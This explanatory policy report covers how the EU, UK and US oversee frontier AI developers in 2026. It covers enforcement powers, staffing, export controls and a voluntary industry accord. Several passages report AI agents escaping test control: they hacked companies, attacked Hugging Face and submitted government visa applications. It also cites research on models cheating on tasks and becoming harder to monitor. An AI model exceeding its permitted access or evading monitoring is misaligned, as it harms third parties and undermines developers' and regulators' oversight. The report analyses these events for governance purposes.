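Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 9 October Virkkunen convened the scientific panel to discuss these and other cases in which developers or evaluators had lost control of agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. She reportedly also confirmed an investigation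 of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only formal steps the article describes are requests for information.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports. She said the companies had answered the earlier requests and the office was analysing the replies. ECO calls the new questions a request for information and does not mention a formal decision, but Article 91 requires the companies to answer either way.

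Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. When asked, she said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents as the act requires. Both statements can be true if the companies reported the cases they knew about and the press found others, or if the incidents in the press involved developers she did not name. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. The code of practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the period starts only when they learn that their model was involved, so a stricter deadline would not help with incidents the developer has missed.

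The Commission is still better informed than the Australian government was about Medicare, because it had a legal channel for reports and learned of the Hugging Face attack before the public did. But without a complete list of incidents, the AI Office can't tell whether it is dealing with a few accidents or a common failure of control.

### Do the rules cover models in testing?

Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts argue the AI Act does not apply to the models behind these incidents while they are in testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, the rules cover a provider only once it places a model on the EU market, either separately or inside one of its own products. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions.

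A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but that they do if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The act's wording gives this reading little support, because it defines placing on the market as supplying a model for distribution or use, and a break-in doesn't supply the model to anyone. The exception for real-world testing fits a little better, although it is meant for planned trials. The reading does have a clear purpose, since an agent that breaks into a company does the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling the model.

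Other parts of the act support the Commission more strongly. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale or use. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release. A developer could answer that both duties bind only "providers", and that a company is not the provider of a model it has never released. The voluntary code of practice also covers incidents and corrective measures, but signing it does not extend the scope of the law.

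The dispute matters little for the questions sent so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the market, and how they contain and monitor agents in tests is some evidence of whether they can meet their duties for those models. The dispute would matter much more for a fine, because the Commission would have to show that the rules applied to the model that escaped. The Hugging Face attack also took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The duties had applied for almost a year, but a company would have a strong argument against a penalty for conduct that the Commission could not yet punish.

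Punto Informatico suggests that the official's broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and developers. If the developers won in court, the EU's rules would have much the same gap as China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which do not cover models that a company uses only internally. The Commission could still act once a company released the model.

### The pace of enforcement

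As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation, formal proceedings, binding commitment, order or fine involving a provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act. In Lisbon, Virkkunen said the first step is always a request for information and that an investigation was possible.

Christoph considers the Digital Services Act the closest precedent. Its duties began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023, and the Commission sent X its first formal request about seven weeks later. The Commission opened proceedings against X that December and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, among others. It imposed its first fine, €120 million on X, in December 2025.

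The AI Office sent its first requests after 22 days, sooner than the Commission did under the earlier law, but it had already spent a year in talks with developers. Four months after its powers took effect, it had not publicly opened proceedings, whereas the Commission had opened them against X by the same stage. The difference is small, and the AI cases are probably harder, since X's early breaches included a misleading verification badge design that anyone with an account could see. The office also has fewer experienced staff than the team that enforced the earlier law.

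If the office now moved at the pace of the X case, its first fine would come in about November 2028. A fine that late could still deter other developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have replaced the models involved several times by then. Interim measures are the Commission's main way to stop a dangerous model quickly, and it has not yet used them under the AI Act.

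## Staff, money and technical access

The EU AI Office can demand access to a frontier model, but it needs skilled staff to use that access. Suppose the office wants to find out whether a developer could lose control of its newest agent. The developer can answer a general question about safety with a general reassurance, so an official has to know enough to ask for specific evidence, such as the records of every test in which the agent tried to reach the internet. A colleague must then judge the answer and notice if the company tested an older version or gave the agent too little time to find a way out. If the answer is unconvincing, engineers have to build and run a better test. Lawyers must then defend the result in court, where the company's experts will attack the test's design.

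The Commission has already lost a large case over a weak technical analysis. In 2009 it fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion over rebates to computer manufacturers. In 2022 the General Court annulled the fine because it found gaps and errors in the Commission's analysis of whether the rebates could shut out an equally efficient competitor. Competition economics is an old field with agreed methods, but the AI Office might have to defend tests that its own staff devised a few months earlier.

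### The AI Office's staff and budget

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most capable models, days before its powers began. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives 37 officials. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes Virkkunen telling a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff, and that most of them had technical backgrounds.

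A second unit handles regulation and compliance. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two units have a combined 71 people and should gain about 40 more posts during 2027. If the Commission filled them all and nobody left, the units would have about 111 people. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already called for at least 200 in the two units.

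Thirty-six people may be enough, because only a small number of companies build models with systemic risk. If there were twelve, the unit would have three people for each, but those three would have to read the company's safety reports, follow up its incidents, test its new models and prepare any case against it. AI Founders expects the office to act mainly on complaints rather than check companies systematically. A good tip could save the unit months of work, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

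Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) explains why the office struggles to recruit. Job postings offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office faces political pressure to balance nationalities, although there is probably no formal rule. Europe has few specialists in this field, and many of them prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

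The office has still hired some well-qualified people, including researchers from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute. But its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, tportal reports. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in EU telecoms policy but no direct experience of AI safety. An experienced official may suit the post, since any order the unit proposes has to pass through the Commission's procedures. But he will depend on his staff to judge whether a company's technical answer is sound.

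### The scientific panel

The Commission has tried to make up for some of the shortage with its scientific panel of 60 outside experts, who advise on which models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them. The experts have experience in frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing and serve two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

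The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a dangerous model or one it thinks meets the conditions for systemic risk. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation.

Panel members can't demand documents or order changes themselves. They also advise part-time, so they are better placed to criticise the design of a test than to spend three months running it. They need evidence to justify an alert, and much of it will be inside the companies. The panel will therefore be most useful if the office's staff keep it informed.

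### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has many of the people the AI Office lacks. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, so it can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two AI Office employees moved to it in 2025.

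The institute began with £100 million in 2023. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October, over an unspecified period. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, had requested the increase and welcomed it in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Companies may value the institute's work, but they also have little to fear from it because it cannot give them orders.

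The institute tests models because developers let it. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, citing the annual report of the institute's own parent department.

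The institute also publishes research, including work on "cheating", in which a model pursues something outside its task or breaks the task's stated rules. The findings suggest that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). On 30 November the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter called the pace of progress "highly uncertain" but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

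A developer can refuse the institute access without facing an order or a fine. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving the institute access, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, could do little more than tell a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access.

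Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Trump administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said testing had resumed and now included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

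A legal power to demand access might not have solved this problem. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, and the EU's rules cover a model only once its provider places it on the EU market. US law could also block access. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. If the AI Office demanded access to a model covered by such an order, the developer could not comply with both.

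### Plans for a UK regulator

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. It noted that the UK government elected in 2024 had promised to address the lack of rules for frontier developers but had not yet done so. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, there was still no government bill by September 2026, and no sign of one under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

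The government's own plans are more modest. In October Narayan promised to amend a cybersecurity bill already before parliament to help identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked developers to be transparent, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He offered them the institute's help with evaluations but did not say they would have to accept it.

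The most detailed proposal comes from the House of Commons committee that covers business and science. In September, the chair of another committee had asked in a letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The business committee concluded that they were not. It wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator would be able to require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, block a release and suspend a service. Unlike the EU's rules on models, these safeguards would expressly apply during development.

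Engineers may speak more freely to researchers who cannot punish their employer, which is a reason to keep the institute separate from the regulator. But if the institute passed its findings to the regulator, companies would have a reason to tell it less, so Parliament would probably have to make access compulsory. The committee lists the lack of a power to compel access among ten weaknesses in the current arrangements.

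### Power without enough expertise, and expertise without power

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 71 in the two units that supervise models, about half of them in the safety unit (summer 2026) | About 250, including about 90 technical staff (August 2025) |
| Reported funding | €46.5 million (about $55 million) | £100 million at the start (about $135 million), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
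| Can it demand access to a model? | Yes, if the model is on the EU market | No |
| Can it order a change? | Yes, on the Commission's authority | No |
| Evaluations of frontier models | None announced by early December 2026 | Regular tests before release, with developers' consent |

The funding figures, except the October increase, come from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, as cited by Transformer. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. The AI Office's reported budget was about 0.28 per cent of that sum, or one day's revenue, and the institute's starting budget was about 0.68 per cent, or two and a half days' revenue. If the budgets were meant to last more than a year, these ratios overstate the public bodies' annual funding relative to OpenAI's revenue.

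The institute's expertise has so far produced more results than the AI Office's powers. But the institute has had three years, compared with the AI Office's four months, and the number of vulnerabilities it found does not show how many of them the developers fixed. It also has advantages that no law could give the AI Office, such as London's supply of AI researchers.

The AI Office can make OpenAI and Anthropic answer its questions, but judging the answers is harder. Uuk reports that the November questions also covered claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Few people outside the laboratories could tell whether a plausible answer on that subject was sound.

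### Possible remedies

Higher pay would help the AI Office most directly. Paying 36 specialists $500,000 each would cost $18 million a year, about a third of the office's reported budget if that figure is annual. Many of them could still earn more in industry, and some would use the job as a step towards one at an AI laboratory. Other officials might also resent the higher salaries. Opening the posts to non-EU citizens would cost almost nothing, but the Commission would have to trust more foreign nationals with sensitive findings.

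Freedom from civil service routine can also make a body less accountable to parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting. Ordinary departments also reply slowly, but a government that exempts a body from normal rules should make sure parliament can still question it.

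Fees on developers could pay for better salaries. The EU already charges the largest online platforms for their supervision, up to 0.05 per cent of worldwide net income. That formula would suit AI poorly because a developer that makes a loss would pay nothing. A fee of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise $20 million a year from a company that takes in $20 billion. Companies may contest the details. Meta and TikTok did so successfully in 2025, when the General Court found that the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set its method for calculating the platform fee.

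The larger danger is that a regulator comes to depend on the companies it supervises. If three developers each paid fees covering a third of its budget, an order that drove one of them out of the market would cost the regulator a third of its income. Guaranteeing its budget and sending the fees to the treasury would reduce this risk. Dependence on voluntary support is worse, because the donor can withdraw it. The UK's new AI biosecurity laboratory expects up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than the institute's latest funding increase.

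Outside auditors would let a small regulator check more companies. Uuk reports that in November a group of organisations, including the think tank Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties now depend on what companies declare about themselves. But an auditor whose client chooses and pays it has a reason not to look closely. Between 1998 and 2008, the certification company TÜV Rheinland visited the French breast implant maker PIP eight times, always with notice, and never discovered that PIP was using industrial silicone. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the developer, although many qualified AI testers already work for developers. Working with outside testers can also cause accidents. According to Mondaq, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner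 allowed Anthropic's models to hack three companies.

Countries could also pool their testing. Ten other countries have set up bodies similar to the UK institute, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other governments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. The AI Office and the institute would work well together, since the Office can compel access and the institute knows how to test. But the Commission would need the institute's methods and data to defend a British finding in court, and EU secrecy rules may limit what it can send to the UK in return. Pooling would also make many governments depend on one tester's access. If the White House repeated its September request, every country that relied on the institute could lose its independent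 check on new American models at the same time.

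## The United States: senior officials without a federal AI safety law

In September 2026, a White House request was enough to interrupt British testing of new American models, although Congress has never passed a frontier AI safety law. The United States is therefore a useful test of how far senior officials can restrain developers by rank alone. In October, Trump put some of his highest officials in charge of AI policy, but the government's strongest intervention against a developer came four months earlier and relied on export law.

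### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. He headed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020. Hindustan Times names three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also a member. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part as outsiders.

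Under its reported charter, the Force must study AI risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. It must also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards to the government. Its report must also cover the possible effects of excessive regulation. Any government should weigh the drawbacks of new rules, but these same officials must also keep America ahead in AI. Counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October, their 120 days end on 1 February 2027.

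The Force has no known power to give companies orders, and even a president needs a legal basis to do so. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no law allowed it.

Outside the Force, Ferguson's commission can demand documents and sue, and Hegseth's department can stop buying a company's products. Clayton has little authority over developers in his own post, because the director of national intelligence coordinates spy agencies and does not regulate companies.

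Clayton has still told a developer what to do. Between May and August, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said that officials "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He also said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". Anthropic had good reasons to cooperate with a senior official, including its reputation. A company that saw less reason to cooperate might have refused. The Force was still considering whether to recommend a legal duty to report such incidents.

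Kupor wants officials to be able to check companies' safety claims. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government can still verify compliance and take enforcement action. He also points to existing product liability law. That law can make a developer pay for harm, but usually only after someone has suffered it and proved the cause in court.

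### The White House accord

Five days before he announced the Force, Trump signed a one-page accord with six technology companies. The other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

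Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four commitments:

- **Controls.** The company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and fix any faults.
- **An external auditor.** An independent firm assesses the controls and the monitoring.
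- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports of the internal team and the auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks it. The signatories accepted only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". President Joe Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, when their models were much weaker.

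The accord could have some indirect legal effect, because directors who ignore a written warning about a dangerous model are easier to sue. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let shareholders proceed with a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, for failing to monitor food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. But such a suit protects shareholders rather than the public, and it comes after the damage.

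On 3 December, members of the Force met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the January date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed that audit standards still need to be developed. Some companies may therefore hire auditors before those standards are agreed.

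Working together on standards also carries a legal risk. Private plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, and Crowell & Moring warns that the accord's regular meetings may raise similar concerns. A voluntary accord can't exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law, though Congress could.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

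The federal government's model testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps write standards. It can't require a company to hand over a model, answer a question or fix a fault.

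The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, the restrictions on selling sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. A worrying test result could therefore reach a secretary, Howard Lutnick, who has the power to act on it. But the department also promotes American exports, including AI, and its export powers concern national security rather than safety in general. Lutnick also doesn't have to wait for the centre, and in June 2026 he acted after a warning from a company.

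### The releases that officials stopped or delayed

Officials intervened in the release or sharing of American models at least three times in 2026:

| Models | Who acted | Legal basis | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | Export-control law, though lawyers dispute whether it applied | Only by risking prosecution |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June | White House | None given; a request | Yes, in law |
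| New OpenAI and Anthropic models for British testers, September | White House | None given; a request | Yes, in law |

Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model and was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was a version for the public with extra safeguards. On 2 June Trump had created a voluntary process for the government to examine such models before release, and Anthropic had given officials an early look. Then a researcher at Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, reported a way around Fable's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to the administration.

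At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter forbade the company to give any foreigner access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

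Anthropic called the order disproportionate, arguing that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry and that other public models had similar weaknesses. If so, removing Fable did little to deny attackers this ability. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody in government had raised this with the company.

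Anthropic's engineers met officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

### Did export law allow the order?

The order is difficult to fit into export law. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies the two provisions in Lutnick's letter. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

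The first difficulty is whether these provisions cover models. The department had previously treated a model's weights or source code as controllable, but not the model itself. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not say which item.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Anthropic's customers send questions to its servers and receive answers, but the model stays on those servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress is considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have this power.

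The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners worldwide. Mondaq found no precedent for such a broad requirement on these grounds.

An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers a better argument for the government, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised. If a model explains how to build a controlled device, the answer itself may be controlled technology, and the company clearly releases it to the user. But the letter restricted whole models rather than particular answers, most of which do not yet exist.

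A court might still have upheld the order. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that judges give the government considerable leeway on national security. The 2018 act also exempts most export decisions from the usual form of judicial review, so a challenger must show that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued because it had employees in Canada who used Fable, and argued that the department had exceeded its authority.

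Anthropic could also have gone to court, but it could not safely have ignored the letter while it waited, because a wilful breach of the act can bring up to 20 years in prison. Its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion and it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so a long fight with the government would have been very expensive even if Anthropic had won.

### How voluntary were the requests?

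OpenAI received no such letter. At the White House's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said this should not become the "long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety tests but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

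OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request. But when it announced the limited release on 26 June, Fable was still unavailable to the public, and OpenAI could have expected similar treatment if it had refused. HSF Kramer (2026) questions how voluntary the government's review process is, given that export controls followed Anthropic's cooperation with it. OpenAI probably agreed partly because the Commerce Department had just shown that it could use export controls against a developer.

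Rank helped the government to act quickly. A cabinet secretary stopped one company's leading product within days of a warning from another company's chief executive, whereas the EU AI Office had not announced even a formal proceeding four months after its powers took effect. But Anthropic switched off its models because it faced prosecution if it disobeyed an order made under a statute, and without that statute the secretary could only have asked it to do so.

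The government acted quickly but without clear rules. The letter gave no reason for the restrictions, so other developers could not tell which faults would bring a similar order. The 2 June process was not supposed to create a compulsory approval regime, but the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, calls the order exactly that. It also suspects unequal treatment. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had given an American company that label. Mythos's abilities gave officials a real reason to worry, and these events do not prove that the June order was retaliation, though published criteria would have made it easier to tell.

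Export controls are also a poor substitute for a safety law because they restrict foreigners' access. A developer that could verify nationality might keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. It could probably also keep running one internally with American staff, even though several of the 2026 incidents began in companies' own tests.

### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The commission's main authority comes from the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which Congress extended in 1938 to ban "unfair or deceptive" practices as well as unfair competition. The commission can demand documents and testimony, and a court can enforce the demand, so companies can't refuse as they can when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes a request.

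To prove that a practice is unfair, the commission must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted that a hotel company's poor data security could be unfair, so a developer's failure to contain its agents might be too. Unfairness would be harder to prove if an agent broke into a company's server without harming any consumer. Deception might be easier to prove if a developer falsely told customers that it had carried out the accord's audits.

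The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under this law. It first obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. An investigation of the 2026 incidents could therefore take years to produce a fine, though an order might require outside audits sooner.

The White House can influence how far the investigation goes. The president has been able to dismiss FTC commissioners at will since the Supreme Court's removal ruling in June, and the commission's chair is also a vice-chair of the Force. The Justice Department has also centralised its AI cases. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes an internal memorandum of 13 October under which a new task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation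 or settle a case. Advance notice should prevent two offices from contradicting each other, but it also gives political appointees an early chance to discourage a case.

### Designs for a federal body

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which resembles the accord and the state laws. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill includes internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. Other proposals concern who should write and enforce the rules.

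The Treasury backs a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 member firms, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Their fees fund it. FINRA is powerful because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. Without a similar statute, an AI company could avoid a penalty by leaving the new body.

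An AI version of FINRA would have far fewer members, so it would depend heavily on each one's fees. If Congress copied FINRA's structure, the president would not appoint or dismiss the board directly, but he probably could dismiss the leaders of the public agency that supervised it. That agency would matter a great deal, because a private body needs government supervision when it enforces the law. For this reason, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

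A bill by two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would instead create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. A public board would not need companies to join, and Congress could let it give them orders directly. The board would be close to the government's model testers and export officials, but also to a secretary whose job includes promoting American technology. If its members could make binding rules or impose penalties, the removal ruling would very probably let the president dismiss them at will, a problem Sunstein's proposed commission shares. Congress might have more room to protect its members if the board only investigated and advised, but developers could then ignore it.

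Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, favours independent standard-setting instead of an agency. In American accounting, for example, a private board writes the standards and the SEC requires listed companies to follow them. The board has no power to punish anyone, and the president can't dismiss its members. In AI, the accord's auditors could check developers against a respected standard, and courts or insurers could use it to judge whether a developer had been careful. But the experts who write it would often come from the companies, and a developer could reject it without facing an order to comply until a public body adopted it.

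### State laws and the federal challenge

States have gone further than Congress. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is only 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow, so a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, which apparently hurt nobody, might not count.

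New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring, and California has added a process for validating AI auditors. Developers must meet these requirements whether or not the White House wants to enforce the accord.

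The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge them in court, and the department's new AI task force has taken over that work. The department has a difficult case because a state law gives way only when it conflicts with federal law, and there is no federal AI safety law. An executive order can't substitute for one. The department can still argue that one state is regulating business throughout the country, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument against a California law on pork, most of which came from pigs raised in other states.

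Congress could override the states, though it has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Mondaq's *The Genesis Mission And State Attorneys General AI Task Force* reports that a bipartisan group of state attorneys general formed its own task force that November to resist federal attempts to displace state laws. Developers might accept stricter duties in return for a single set of rules under a federal safety statute. But a statute that overrode state law and contained only the accord's four steps, without penalties, would leave developers with fewer enforceable duties than they have now.

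## How regulated companies weaken a regulator

Large AI developers can avoid restraint by lobbying for a weak federal safety law. A company can also persuade the legislature to underfund the regulator, take over so much of the regulator's technical work that officials can't check the results, or base itself in a country whose regulator is slow.

It is easy to see company influence where there is none, because a government may delay a rule at companies' request or because it already wanted to, and the companies benefit either way. The best evidence is a record showing that a company asked for something specific and that officials did it because the company asked, but more often only the request is on record.

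### Lobbying over budget and powers: Fannie Mae and OFHEO

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are American companies that buy home loans from banks, which can then lend again. Congress created them, but private shareholders owned them. They could borrow cheaply because investors assumed the government would rescue them. In 1992 Congress set up the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to keep them solvent.

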